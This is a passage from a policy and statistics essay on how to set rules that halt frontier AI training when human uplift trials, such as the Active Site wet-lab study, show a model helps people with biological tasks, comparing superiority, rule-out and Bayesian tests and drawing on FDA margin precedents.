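They go further where public health is at stake, doubting that a lack of evidence justifies doing nothing. Their examples included the possible spread of BSE from cows to people and a suspected link between antimony in cot mattresses and infant deaths. Seven months later, the British government said that BSE had probably infected people. An inquiry into the mattresses found no evidence that antimony had caused the deaths. In both cases, a lack of clear evidence was a poor guide, and better data were needed to find out.

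### Both rules on the Active Site result

Hong and colleagues designed their trial around a superiority test, and under that test the result would not halt training. A rule-out test with a margin of 2 would halt it, because the 95% interval extends to 2.62. The rule-out test would also halt training at the looser 5% level, where the upper end of the interval is about 2.20. With a margin of 3, training would continue.

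The gap between the rules is easier to see in counts. Suppose five people succeed in the internet arm, as they did, and the number in the AI arm varies:

| Successes among the 77 people with AI | Superiority test | Rule-out test, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Continue | Continue |
| 3 to 12 | Continue | Halt |
| 13 or more | Halt | Halt |

The AI arm actually had four successes. For training to continue under the rule-out test, it would have had to do less than half as well as the internet arm. The trial passed only narrowly at a margin of 3, because a fifth success with AI would have pushed the upper end just above 3.

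### How often each rule would be wrong

The team planned for about 75 people per arm, which would have given 90% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%. The actual rate in the internet arm was only 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An odds ratio of 2 here corresponds to a success rate of 12.3%, or a risk ratio of about 1.9. A superiority rule would therefore miss an effect of that size about two times in three.

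Even these figures look too high for the team's test, Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than a normal approximation when counts are small. The normal approximation gives a power of roughly a third for an odds ratio of 2. Adding up the probabilities over every possible pair of counts gives 24%, so the rule would miss an effect of that size about three times in four. For an odds ratio of 3, the same calculation gives a power of 59%.

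The same exact method gives the chance of a halt under each rule, with 77 and 76 people and a true internet rate of 6.6%:

| True effect of the model | Superiority test (5%) | Rule-out, margin 2 (2.5%) | Rule-out, margin 3 (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | 2% | 79% | 53% |
| Success rate doubles | 29% | 97% | 86% |
| Success rate triples | 73% | Over 99% | 97% |

A rough calculation shows where the 79% comes from. With about five successes expected in each arm, the standard error of the log risk ratio is about 0.61. The upper end of the interval falls below 2 only if the observed ratio is below about 0.6. If the model makes no difference, chance produces a ratio that low about 20% of the time, so the rule halts training in the other 80%.

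In a trial this small, the superiority test usually lets training continue even if the model doubles success, and the rule-out test usually halts it even if the model has no effect. Under the rule-out test with a margin of 2, a halt is only about 1.2 times as likely for a model that doubles success as for one with no effect, so a halt is weak evidence that the model raises success.

Even if both arms had succeeded at the planned 18.8%, a rule-out test with a margin of 2 would still have halted training about 46% of the time. A trial with good power to detect a large uplift can have poor power to exclude a smaller one, so a rule-out test needs its own sample-size calculation.

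### How many people a rule-out test needs

Suppose the model has no effect, each arm has n people and a true success rate of p, and the trial should exclude the margin 90% of the time.

1. The logarithm of the observed risk ratio is roughly normal, with standard error SE = √(2(1 − p)/(np)).
2. The 95% interval excludes M if the observed logarithm plus 1.96 × SE is below ln M.
3. For this to happen 90% of the time, ln M must be at least (1.96 + 1.28) × SE.
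4. Solving for n gives n = 2 × (1 − p)/p × (3.24/ln M)².

For a margin of 2 and a success rate of 6.6%, this is 2 × 14.2 × 21.9, or about 620 people per arm. At 30% it is about 100. The more accurate score method, the kind Hong and colleagues used for their interval, gives about 650 and 110. The formula gives these approximate sizes for other margins and success rates:

| Margin | 6.6% succeed | 18.8% succeed | 30% succeed |
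|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,800 per arm | 550 per arm | 300 per arm |
| 2 | 620 per arm | 190 per arm | 100 per arm |
| 3 | 250 per arm | 75 per arm | 40 per arm |

So the planned Active Site trial would have been about the right size to rule out a tripling of the success rate if the internet group had succeeded as often as assumed. Ruling out a doubling at that group's actual success rate would take around 1,300 people, more than eight times as many as took part.

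These numbers assume that the model doesn't help at all. If the true ratio were 1.32, the team's pooled estimate, excluding a doubling at the 6.6% rate would take about 1,500 people per arm. A model with a modest real benefit, well below the margin, is therefore much harder to clear than a useless one. (A superiority test isn't cheap either. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 90% power takes about 350 people per arm at the 5% level.)

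The precision of the trial's result depends more on the number of successes than on the number of participants. For a margin of 2, the trial needs about 85 successes across both arms if successes are rare, and about 65 if 30% of people succeed. A rule could therefore require the organizers to keep recruiting until they reach a set total number of successes, which they can count without knowing who had AI. This would protect the trial from a wrong guess about success rates, which weakened Active Site's trial.

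An easier task also reduces the number of participants needed, but it can make the test meaningless. The cell culture interval excludes a doubling, but a doubling was impossible because more than 55% of the internet arm succeeded at the task. The Opus 4 trial had the same ceiling problem.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends a task that almost nobody can finish without AI. That makes uplift easier to see, but it can make a rule-out test based on the risk ratio impossible to pass. If nobody in the internet arm succeeds, the interval has no upper limit and training halts whatever happens in the AI arm. With Active Site's numbers and a margin of 2, at least two people in the internet arm would have to succeed before training could continue, even if everyone with AI failed.

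A task that 20% to 30% of people can finish with only the internet seems a reasonable compromise for a margin of 2. It leaves room for the success rate to double and keeps the trial to a few hundred people. If the real task is much harder, the trial would need a different measure, such as the difference between the two success rates.

### The case for requiring proof of danger

The best argument for a superiority test is the 79% in the table above. A rule that halts training for that share of useless models is close to a ban, and it would impose a halt with hardly any evidence that the model is dangerous. Governments don't usually make people prove that an activity is harmless before they begin. According to *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, when a product in the European Union doesn't need prior approval, private individuals, consumer associations or public authorities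 may have to demonstrate its risk. This arrangement favors innovation and economic freedom.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of P < 0.005, stricter than the usual 5% level, for new claims about AI's effects, because the field is young and false positives set bad precedents. With five successes in the internet arm and a one-sided test, the Active Site trial would have needed 18 successes in the AI arm to meet that threshold. It would have detected a true doubling of the success rate only about 7% of the time.

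That standard makes sense for scientific claims, because other researchers may build on a false claim but can usually return later to an effect that a small study missed. It is much less suitable for a halt rule, because training would continue while researchers ran the next study. The same guidelines suggest equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect, and ask them to state in a trial's abstract whether it is designed to show superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. A developer that wants to claim its model is safe would need a non-inferiority or equivalence trial.

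Superiority tests also give a developer that wants to keep training a reason to run a weak trial. With 20 people per arm and a success rate of 6.6% in the internet arm, a model that doubles that rate would trigger a halt only about 4% of the time. Otherwise, the developer could truthfully report that it found no significant uplift. Under a rule-out test, the same developer would want the largest and most precise trial it could run.

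A minimum sample size would limit this problem without changing what the trial must show. A superiority rule is credible if the trial has 90% power to detect an uplift at the margin, and if that power is checked against the success rate that actually occurs. But the rule must also specify what happens when a trial falls short of its planned power, as Active Site's did. If such a trial doesn't count and training continues, the developer still benefits from a weak trial. If training stops until a better trial is finished, the developer already bears part of the burden of proof.

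### The case for requiring proof of safety

Several proposals would require developers to show safety from the start. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit AI development above a certain level of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety. It criticizes policies based on tests for dangerous capabilities because they let developers continue until the danger appears. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and Krueger, 2024) would require developers to show that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also makes developers responsible for demonstrating safety, while governments decide how much risk is acceptable.

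This division of labor is practical because the developer controls access to the model, including versions without safeguards, and can usually pay for a larger trial. Medicine already works this way in the European Union, where companies pay for most of the studies behind an application. *The Epistemic Policies of Anti-Ageing Medicines in the European Union* says that regulators treat a medicine as dangerous and ineffective until the company shows otherwise.

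In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful uplift trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioral science and guard more against missed effects than false alarms, because overlooking a model that helps an attacker cause a catastrophe is the worse error. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern. If the result is not significant, they want an equivalence test before anyone claims that the model is safe.

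Their advice is less demanding than it sounds, because their example of the smallest effect of concern is a fivefold uplift. Even with so few successes, the Active Site trial had about 99% power to detect a fivefold rise from 6.6%, and its interval excludes a rise that large. People who agree on whether a trial must show danger or show safety can therefore still disagree about the decision if they use different margins.

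One objection is that nobody can meet the burden of showing safety. *Taking control* acknowledges that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. A rule-out test requires much less, since it covers one group of people, one task and one margin, and a few hundred participants can be enough. But this narrow scope also limits what a pass means. It would provide only a small part of the safety case that Wasil and colleagues want, which includes evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security and emergency plans.

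The objection is stronger if even the smallest adequate trial is too large or slow to run. A requirement for 1,300 people to spend eight weeks in a laboratory could stop training because nobody can complete the trial before the model is out of date. The people writing the rule should publish how many participants it requires and the chance that a harmless model passes. If that chance is close to zero, the rule is effectively a ban, and they should justify it on those grounds.

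A second objection is that a careless trial makes a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model raises success 2.2-fold for people who use it, but a quarter of the AI arm never uses it. The true difference between the arms is then only 1.9-fold, and a large enough trial would show that it is below a margin of 2. Use of AI in the internet arm also shrinks the difference. In the Active Site trial, four people in the internet arm reported occasionally using AI tools, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Removing those four people did not change any conclusions, but a rule-out test should still set minimum standards for training, use of the model and separation of the arms, and the model should not pass if the trial fails to meet them.

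Carelessness also helps the developer under a superiority test, because it makes a significant result less likely. Mistakes that make the two arms more alike help the developer under both kinds of test, but random noise helps only under a superiority test.

### Objections to using either test

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject both requiring a trial to show danger and requiring it to show safety. In their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, five with ChatGPT o1 and five with only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT completed all three days of work, compared with one person without it. The team concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to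 measure. They would rather record in detail where people get stuck and how they use the model.

Those observations are valuable because they can show problems that a pass-or-fail count would never reveal. An earlier version of the model, for example, kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. But variation between people is a reason to use random assignment and larger groups, not to give up on tests. The team also says that regulators do not currently use these studies for "go/no-go" decisions, but whether to halt training is such a decision. With three successes against one, a superiority test would let training continue and a rule-out test would halt it. Without a rule set in advance, someone would have to choose between continuing and halting after seeing the result.

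*A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* warns that food regulators should never let statistics decide safety automatically. It recommends using difference tests and equivalence tests together to inform expert judgment. Reporting both would also be useful in an uplift trial, because together they distinguish a model that clearly helps a little from one whose effect is unknown. Leaving the final decision to judgment is harder to accept when the people judging have a stake in the result.

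### Letting earlier tests set the default

Regulators can presume that some products are dangerous without presuming it of all of them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* uses equivalence tests for field studies and starts from the assumption that a pesticide harms bees, because a pesticide reaches this stage only if simpler tests have failed to exclude a risk.

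A halt rule could work the same way, starting with cheap tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. A model that clearly fails to provide useful help would need no human trial, while one that does well would go to a rule-out trial, with the burden of proof on its developer. This would set a clear next step for models in Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" and avoid subjecting clearly weak models to the high false-halt rate of a small rule-out trial. The screening tests would need to be strict, though, because a dangerous model that they wrongly cleared would never reach the trial.

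For models that reach the trial, a rule-out test is the better default if the trial is large enough for a harmless model to pass. Unlike a superiority test, it gives the developer a reason to produce good evidence. Preferring it also depends on a judgment about harm. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* treats burdens of proof as merely a way to give more weight to avoiding certain harms. If that is right, someone who thinks a false halt is as bad as a missed trigger has little reason to favor a rule-out test.

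## Deciding how much uplift is too much

Choosing a margin of 2 or 3 because it is a convenient round number is a poor basis for deciding whether to stop training. Drug regulators have had to defend similar numbers for decades, using past data, expert judgment and a sense of how large a trial people can afford.

### Margins for effectiveness

The maker of a new heart-attack drug often can't ethically test it against a placebo, because a treatment that saves lives already exists. It tests the drug against that treatment instead, to show that the new drug is not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) bases the margin for "not much worse" on two numbers. M1 is the whole effect of the existing treatment, estimated from earlier trials. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable.

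FDA's evaluation of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, shows the steps:

1. Earlier trials of an older drug, streptokinase, together showed that it cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% lower bound of 2.1.
2. FDA used the cautious figure, 2.1 points, as M1.
3. It decided that a new drug must keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points.
4. The reteplase trial excluded an increase in deaths of 1.05 points, and FDA approved the drug.

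The control drug's assumed effect (M1) is estimated from data, but setting the margin at half of it is a judgment, partly about feasibility. FDA acknowledges that large cardiovascular trials rarely use a stricter margin, even where one might be clinically reasonable, because the trial would usually become too large to run.

Uplift has no M1 because there is no benefit to preserve, and the FDA says this guidance does not cover drug safety. A halt rule can still follow the guidance in distinguishing between what can be determined from evidence and what someone has to choose.

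### Margins for differences and side effects

Generic drugs have to meet a simpler standard. According to FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on bioequivalence, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's should usually lie between 80% and 125%. Certara's *Where did the 80-125% bioequivalence criteria come from* traces the range to a judgment that differences of up to 20% do not matter clinically. The upper limit is 125% because analysts compare the drugs on a logarithmic scale, where 1.25 (1/0.8) is as far above 1 as 0.8 is below it.

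The range varies by drug. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) recommends adjusted criteria for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, for which small differences in dose can cause serious harm. A halt rule could likewise set a stricter margin for help with a contagious pathogen than with a poison. FDA also allows a different analysis for drugs whose absorption varies widely within the same person. That would be a bad precedent for uplift, because the noise in a trial has no bearing on how much harm people should tolerate.

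The limit for heart-rhythm effects has a better empirical basis. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, and this can lead to a dangerous arrhythmia. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a guideline shared by American, European and Japanese regulators, sets the threshold of concern at about 5 milliseconds, because drugs with average effects up to about that size do not appear to cause the arrhythmia. A drug passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for its average effect is below 10 milliseconds.

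The gap between 5 and 10 milliseconds allows for noise, but how much protection it gives depends on the trial's precision. With a standard error of 3 milliseconds, a drug passes only if its estimated effect is below about 5. With a standard error of 1, a drug with an estimated effect of 8 also passes. A halt rule that sets its level of concern at a doubling but tests against a tripling would have the same weakness, because a large trial would routinely clear models that raise success 2.5-fold.

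Regulators can set a cautious limit here because failing the test leads to closer heart monitoring in later trials and doesn't block the drug. The limit has also become less rigid. Under FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), a company that could not run the standard study can sometimes argue from all its evidence that the risk is low, even if the interval reaches 10 milliseconds.

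### The diabetes rule and its withdrawal

The closest precedent for an uplift margin is a rule about heart attacks and strokes in people taking diabetes drugs. The rule followed a 2007 analysis of the drug rosiglitazone that raised concerns about heart attacks (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*). The analysis combined 42 trials and suggested a 43% increase.

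FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two limits on the risk ratio for serious cardiovascular events. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. FDA added that a point estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

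The 1.3 limit can be traced to FDA's advisory committee, most of whose members had considered an upper limit of 1.2 to 1.4 reasonable (FDA 2018). The 1.8 looks more like a compromise. BioCentury's *Diabetes safety test* (2008) described FDA's policy as a middle path between those who wanted full cardiovascular trials before approval and those who wanted none unless there was a warning sign.

Trial size probably mattered as well. If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, a trial needs about 122 cardiovascular events for a 90% chance of excluding a risk ratio of 1.8, and about 611 for the same chance of excluding 1.3. SUSTAIN-6, a pre-approval trial designed to record at least 122 events, enrolled 3,297 patients. SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of another drug, enrolled 16,492 patients and recorded 1,222 events.

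By 2018, companies had completed eight such trials. None showed excess cardiovascular risk, and some showed a reduction. The advisory committee still voted to keep requiring every new drug to exclude an unacceptable increase, but only by 10 to 9, according to AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials*. The FDA withdrew the rule in a 2020 draft guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*. In place of the two ratios, it recommended minimum numbers of patients, including at least 1,500 who had taken the drug for a year. Committee members had wanted further trials to depend on warning signs in a drug's own data.

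A halt rule should also have a review date, but a run of reassuring results would be a weaker reason to drop it than to drop a testing rule for diabetes drugs. A new diabetes drug is often closely related to drugs that companies have already tested. Developers build each new AI model to be more capable than the last, so earlier passes are weaker evidence about the new model.

### Deriving a margin from a threat model

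A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause harm, how, and how much. The simplest version has three terms:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people with basic training make four serious attempts a year to build a biological weapon. Without the new model, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and a success kills 50,000 people on average. Expected harm is 4 × 0.005 × 50,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that the governments writing the rule will accept at most 1,000 more expected deaths a year.

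If the model changes only the chance of success, that chance can double, so the margin is 2. But a helpful model might also encourage people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts rise by a quarter, to five a year, expected harm at the old success rate is already 1,250 deaths. The largest acceptable ratio is then 2,000/1,250, or 1.6. In general:

M = (1 + T/H) / (a × d)

H is expected harm without the model, T is the tolerated increase, and a and d are the factors by which the model multiplies attempts and damage. In the example, a is 1.25 and d is 1.

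T is the political choice, and it resembles FDA's M2. The other terms are matters of fact, but nobody knows them well, and the margin is very sensitive to them:

| Chance of success without the model | Expected deaths a year without it | Margin if 1,000 more are tolerable | Margin if a doubling of expected deaths is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
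| 5% | 10,000 | 0.88 | 1.6 |

In the bottom row, deaths from the extra attempts alone exceed the limit of 1,000, so even a model with no uplift would be unacceptable. A tenfold error in the estimate of attempts or damage would shift the margin just as much.

The last column avoids the problem by defining tolerable harm relative to existing harm. The rule's writers then don't need to know how many deaths to expect today, but they accept 100 extra deaths a year in the top row and 10,000 in the bottom one. Anyone who proposes a margin, such as Anthropic's lower bound of 2.8, should say which kind of tolerance it expresses.

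Safeguards can justify a looser margin. If attackers get the model's full help in only half of attempts and none in the rest, a ratio of 2.2 in the trial becomes 1.6 overall. How much looser the margin can be depends on how well the safeguards work, and the allowance disappears if someone steals the model.

### Ratios and percentage points

A relative margin limits the ratio between the two success rates, and an absolute margin limits the difference in percentage points. The two can lead to opposite decisions:

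| Success without the model | Success after doubling | Points added by doubling | Ratio if the model adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 101 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 | 1.33 |
| 55% | Impossible | Not applicable | 1.18 |

The Active Site result fails a rule-out test with a margin of 2 but would pass one with a margin of 10 points. The 95% interval for the difference between its arms reaches only about 7 points because so few people succeeded in either arm.

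FDA switched from absolute margins to ratios because heart-attack care had improved. Fewer patients on placebo were dying, so even if streptokinase prevented the same share of deaths, it no longer saved 2.1 patients in every 100. For a later drug, tenecteplase, the existing treatment lowered the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the placebo risk. Keeping half of that benefit meant a risk of at most 0.89 times the placebo risk, which gave a margin of 0.89/0.78, or 1.14. The trial's upper limit was 1.104, below the margin, and FDA approved the drug.

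The choice between a ratio and a difference matters even more for uplift, because the success rate in a trial may be far higher than in a real attempt. Suppose a model raises success in the laboratory from 6.6% to 13.2%, and the real chance of success without it is 0.1%. With the model, the real chance becomes 0.2% if the ratio carries over, but 6.7% if the difference does, which implies over 30 times as much harm.

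The ratio seems the more plausible guide, since a real attempt requires many steps and the chances of success at each step multiply. Cardiovascular trials support FDA's view that ratios are more stable, but there is no comparable record for uplift. If a model removes the one obstacle that stops nearly everyone in the real world, the ratio there could be much larger than in the trial.

An absolute figure is better for stating how much harm is tolerable, while a ratio is better for applying a laboratory result to the real world. Where success is already common, the odds ratio is worth considering because success rates cannot exceed 100%. A 55% success rate cannot double, but doubling the odds raises it to 71%, which a trial could still show. The odds ratio is harder to explain to a minister, but the rule can include a table that converts it into success rates.

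### Allowing for what the trial leaves out

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. One threat to validity they describe is an outcome measure that captures only some of the routes that matter for the decision. The Active Site trial, with its separate laboratory tasks, had this problem.

Suppose a real attempt has five steps, and a model raises the chance of passing each one from 60% to 70%. The chance of passing all five rises from 7.8% to 16.8%, a ratio of 2.16. In a trial of only two steps, it would rise from 36% to 49%, a ratio of 1.36. If the margin were set at a ratio of 2, a developer could pass the two-step trial even though its model more than doubles the chance of success in a real attempt.

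If the model helps equally with every step, the margin for a trial that covers k of n steps is the full margin raised to the power k/n. The threat model's margin of 1.6 becomes about 1.26 for a trial that covers half the steps. Specialists could replace the equal-help assumption with their own estimate for each missing step.

This correction requires a much larger trial. With a 30% success rate and a model that has no effect, excluding 1.6 takes about 220 people per arm, while excluding 1.26 takes about 890. A trial that covers more of the attempt avoids the stricter margin, but fewer people will complete it, so it may need just as many participants. If the writers settle for a looser margin because they can't afford a trial large enough for the right one, they should state both margins. Otherwise, later readers will assume they judged the looser margin to be safe.

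The choice of participants leaves a similar gap. Suppose ten novices a year each have a 0.01% chance of success and a model triples it, while one trained biologist has a 2% chance and the model raises it by 30%, to 2.6%. The model then adds three times as many expected successes through the biologist as through all ten novices. A margin set for novices can't cover both groups, so the rule needs either a second trial or a stricter margin for trained people.

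### Choosing the comparison

A ratio of 2 means little until the rule specifies what the other arm may use. Suppose 5% of people succeed with only the internet, and each new model becomes available as an open-weight model before the next one arrives:

| Release | Success with the best earlier open-weight model | Success with the new model | Ratio to internet only | Ratio to open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
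| First | 12% | 18% | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Second | 18% | 27% | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Third | 27% | 40% | 8 | 1.5 |

With a margin of 2 on the estimated ratio, a rule that compares the new model with the internet would halt training at the first release, while a rule that compares it with open-weight models, as Reflection did for Beam, would not halt training even at the third. Once an open-weight model gets more than half of participants through the task, no later model could double the success rate.

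An internet-only comparison has the opposite fault, because it can trigger a halt that prevents little harm. In the first row, the existing open-weight model already has a ratio of 2.4, so a new model that was no better would still trigger a halt.

The baseline for measuring uplift should depend on what the halt can prevent. A developer halting alone can prevent only the harm its model would add to what others already offer, so the best public model is a reasonable baseline. States that can jointly stop all frontier training can prevent any further increase in uplift from that training, so their baseline should be the tools available to everyone on the day the agreement begins. That baseline should stay fixed, because if each new release raised it, the agreement would gradually permit the increase it was meant to prevent.

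Keeping a baseline fixed takes some work. Paskov and colleagues note that AI tools are now so common in everyday work that it is hard to define a control group and keep AI out of it. Their interviewees' proposed solutions include shared conventions for baselines and preserved versions of AI systems. A halt rule could name a specific open-weight model for the organizers to store and reuse in every trial. A third arm with only internet access would show how much the fixed baseline differs from a world without AI.

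### The charge of arbitrariness

Drug companies and statisticians have long complained that such margins are subjective. In comments on FDA's 2010 draft guidance, EFSPI, a federation of European statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, called the choice of M2 subjective and probably often not well understood. EFSPI wanted FDA to require only M1 as proof that a drug works. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that FDA's final version gave no new definition of M2.

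The complaint is partly right. No threat model can show that 1.6 is correct and 1.7 is not, and the margin in the invented example above moved from 1.6 to 8.8 when one uncertain input changed. But a rule that doesn't state a margin still has an implicit one. If a rule halts training whenever uplift is statistically significant at the 5% level, whoever chooses the size of the trial also sets the margin, probably without noticing. With a 6.6% success rate in the internet arm, the smallest observed ratio that triggers a halt is about 2.6 in a trial the size of Active Site's, about 1.3 with 1,000 people per arm, and about 1.15 with 4,000 per arm.

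Expert judgment also implies a margin, because a panel that would continue training after a 1.1-fold increase and stop it after a fivefold one must switch somewhere in between. If the panel never says where, a developer can't know what it has to show, and nobody can check that the panel treats a rival's model the same way. Writing down a margin of 1.6, along with the numbers for attempts, damage and tolerated deaths behind it, at least lets critics say which numbers they dispute.

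## Combining the trial with earlier evidence through a Bayesian threshold

Before the Active Site trial ended, dozens of people had forecast its result, and other researchers had tested models of the same generation on written biology tasks. Neither the superiority test nor the rule-out test uses any of this. With only nine successes in the trial, that is a lot of evidence to leave out. A Bayesian rule puts it in the prior, updates the prior with the trial data, and bases the decision on the posterior:

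halt if Pr(ρ ≥ a) > c

Here ρ is the true risk ratio, a is the margin, and c is the highest probability of ρ ≥ a that the rule's writers will accept. With a = 2 and c = 10%, training stops if, after the trial, there is more than a 10% chance that the model at least doubles the success rate.

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, describes the same kind of criterion for drugs. A company must show that a drug probably works, so c is high. A halt rule can set c low, because even a small chance that a model is dangerous may justify stopping.

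Both earlier tests are roughly special cases of this rule with a flat prior, which treats every value of the log risk ratio as equally likely. Halting when Pr(ρ > 1) exceeds 95% is then close to a one-sided superiority test at the 5% level, and halting when Pr(ρ ≥ 2) exceeds 2.5% is close to a rule-out test with a margin of 2.

### One update, step by step

The arithmetic is easiest on a log scale, where no uplift is 0 and a doubling is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose the prior is centered on the 2.25-fold uplift that the forecasters' median predictions implied, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale.

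1. The trial's ratio of 0.79 has a logarithm of −0.236. Its 95% interval, 0.24 to 2.62, implies a standard error of (ln 2.62 − ln 0.24)/3.92, or 0.61.
2. Precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard error or standard deviation. It is 2.69 for the trial and 4 for the prior.
3. The posterior's center is the average of the two centers, weighted by precision: (4 × 0.811 − 2.69 × 0.236)/6.69 = 0.390. That is a ratio of 1.48.
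4. The posterior's standard deviation is 1/√6.69, or 0.387.
5. A doubling lies (0.693 − 0.390)/0.387 = 0.78 standard deviations above the center. The normal distribution puts 22% of its probability beyond that point.

The same steps with two other priors give very different answers:

| Prior | Center (95% range) | Chance of a doubling or more before the trial | Posterior center | Chance of a doubling or more after the trial |
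|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | Undefined | 0.79 | 6% |
| Forecasters (SD 0.5) | 2.25 (0.84–6.0) | 59% | 1.48 | 22% |
| Skeptical (SD 0.35) | 1 (0.50–2.0) | 2% | 0.94 | 0.7% |

If c is 10%, training halts under the forecasters' prior and continues under the other two. If c is 5%, it also halts under the flat prior. The trial moved both informative priors a long way, but they started so far apart that they still differ by a factor of about 30.

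These figures are approximate because the normal approximation is poor with only nine successes. Calculating the standard error directly from the counts gives 0.65 instead of 0.61, which changes the three figures to 8%, 25% and 0.8%.

The priors matter much less in a large trial. Suppose a trial with ten times as many participants found a ratio of 1.32. The chance of a doubling or more would be 1.6% with the flat prior, 2.7% with the forecasters' prior and 0.2% with the skeptical prior, so training would continue under all three at a c of 5%.

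A flat prior isn't neutral, because it unrealistically gives a ratio between 100 and 200 the same probability as one between 1 and 2. The FDA warns that when data are sparse, a supposedly noninformative prior can give weight to implausible values and strongly affect the result.

### Setting c

FDA describes three ways to set the criterion. The first is to calibrate it to keep the false-positive rate at a conventional level, usually 2.5% one-sided. FDA suggests this for trials that use Bayesian methods to manage a complicated design, or that have no relevant earlier evidence.

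Calibrating c to a fixed error rate would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to use earlier evidence. Suppose the writers want a trial as precise as Active Site's to have only a 2.5% chance of clearing a model that doubles success. They would need a c of about 14% with the forecasters' prior and about 0.35% with the skeptical one. Because the change in c exactly cancels the change in prior, training would continue in both cases only if the observed ratio was below 0.60, which the rule-out test already requires.

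The second way is to take the posterior at face value. If it gives a 22% chance of a doubling or more, the writers decide whether that chance is acceptable. FDA says this requires a prior that accurately and comprehensively reflects the outside evidence. The third way is to choose the criterion that minimizes expected loss, so c follows from how much worse a missed trigger is than a false halt.

Under the second and third approaches, the prior affects how often the rule makes mistakes. With a = 2, c = 10% and a standard error of 0.61, the rule performs like this:

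| Prior | Training halts if the observed ratio is above | Chance of a halt if the model has no effect | Chance of a halt if it doubles success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.92 | 56% | 90% |
| Forecasters | 0.49 | 88% | 99% |
| Skeptical | 3.4 | 2% | 19% |

The prior therefore also sets the default decision. The skeptical prior gives only a 2% chance of a doubling before any trial, so a rule with a c of 10% would let training continue without one. The forecasters' prior starts at 59%, so training would stop until a trial brought the probability below 10%. Two governments with different priors could agree on a and c and still disagree about whether trial evidence is needed to stop training or to allow it.

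The FDA recommends calculating such figures under several "design priors", or assumptions about what the truth might be, and keeping these separate from the "analysis prior" used in the final decision. If half of tested models had no effect and half doubled success, about 47% of halts under the forecasters' prior would be false, compared with about 10% under the skeptical prior. But using the skeptical prior would miss four out of five dangerous models.

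FDA discusses skeptical priors as a form of caution, for example when several closely related drugs have already failed, though they have not been standard practice in drug development. In a halt rule, a skeptical prior is less cautious because it assigns low probability to large effects, which makes it easier to keep training. A cautious prior for a halt rule should be centered at or near the margin.

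### Expert forecasts as a prior

During the Active Site trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, which give the 2.25-fold ratio used in the worked example.

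Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, a doubling, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%, a ratio of 1.33. If priors based on these predictions each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of a doubling or more after the trial is 17% with the superforecasters' prior and 6% with the virologists'. At a c of 10%, training would stop if the rule used the superforecasters' prior but continue if it used the virologists'.

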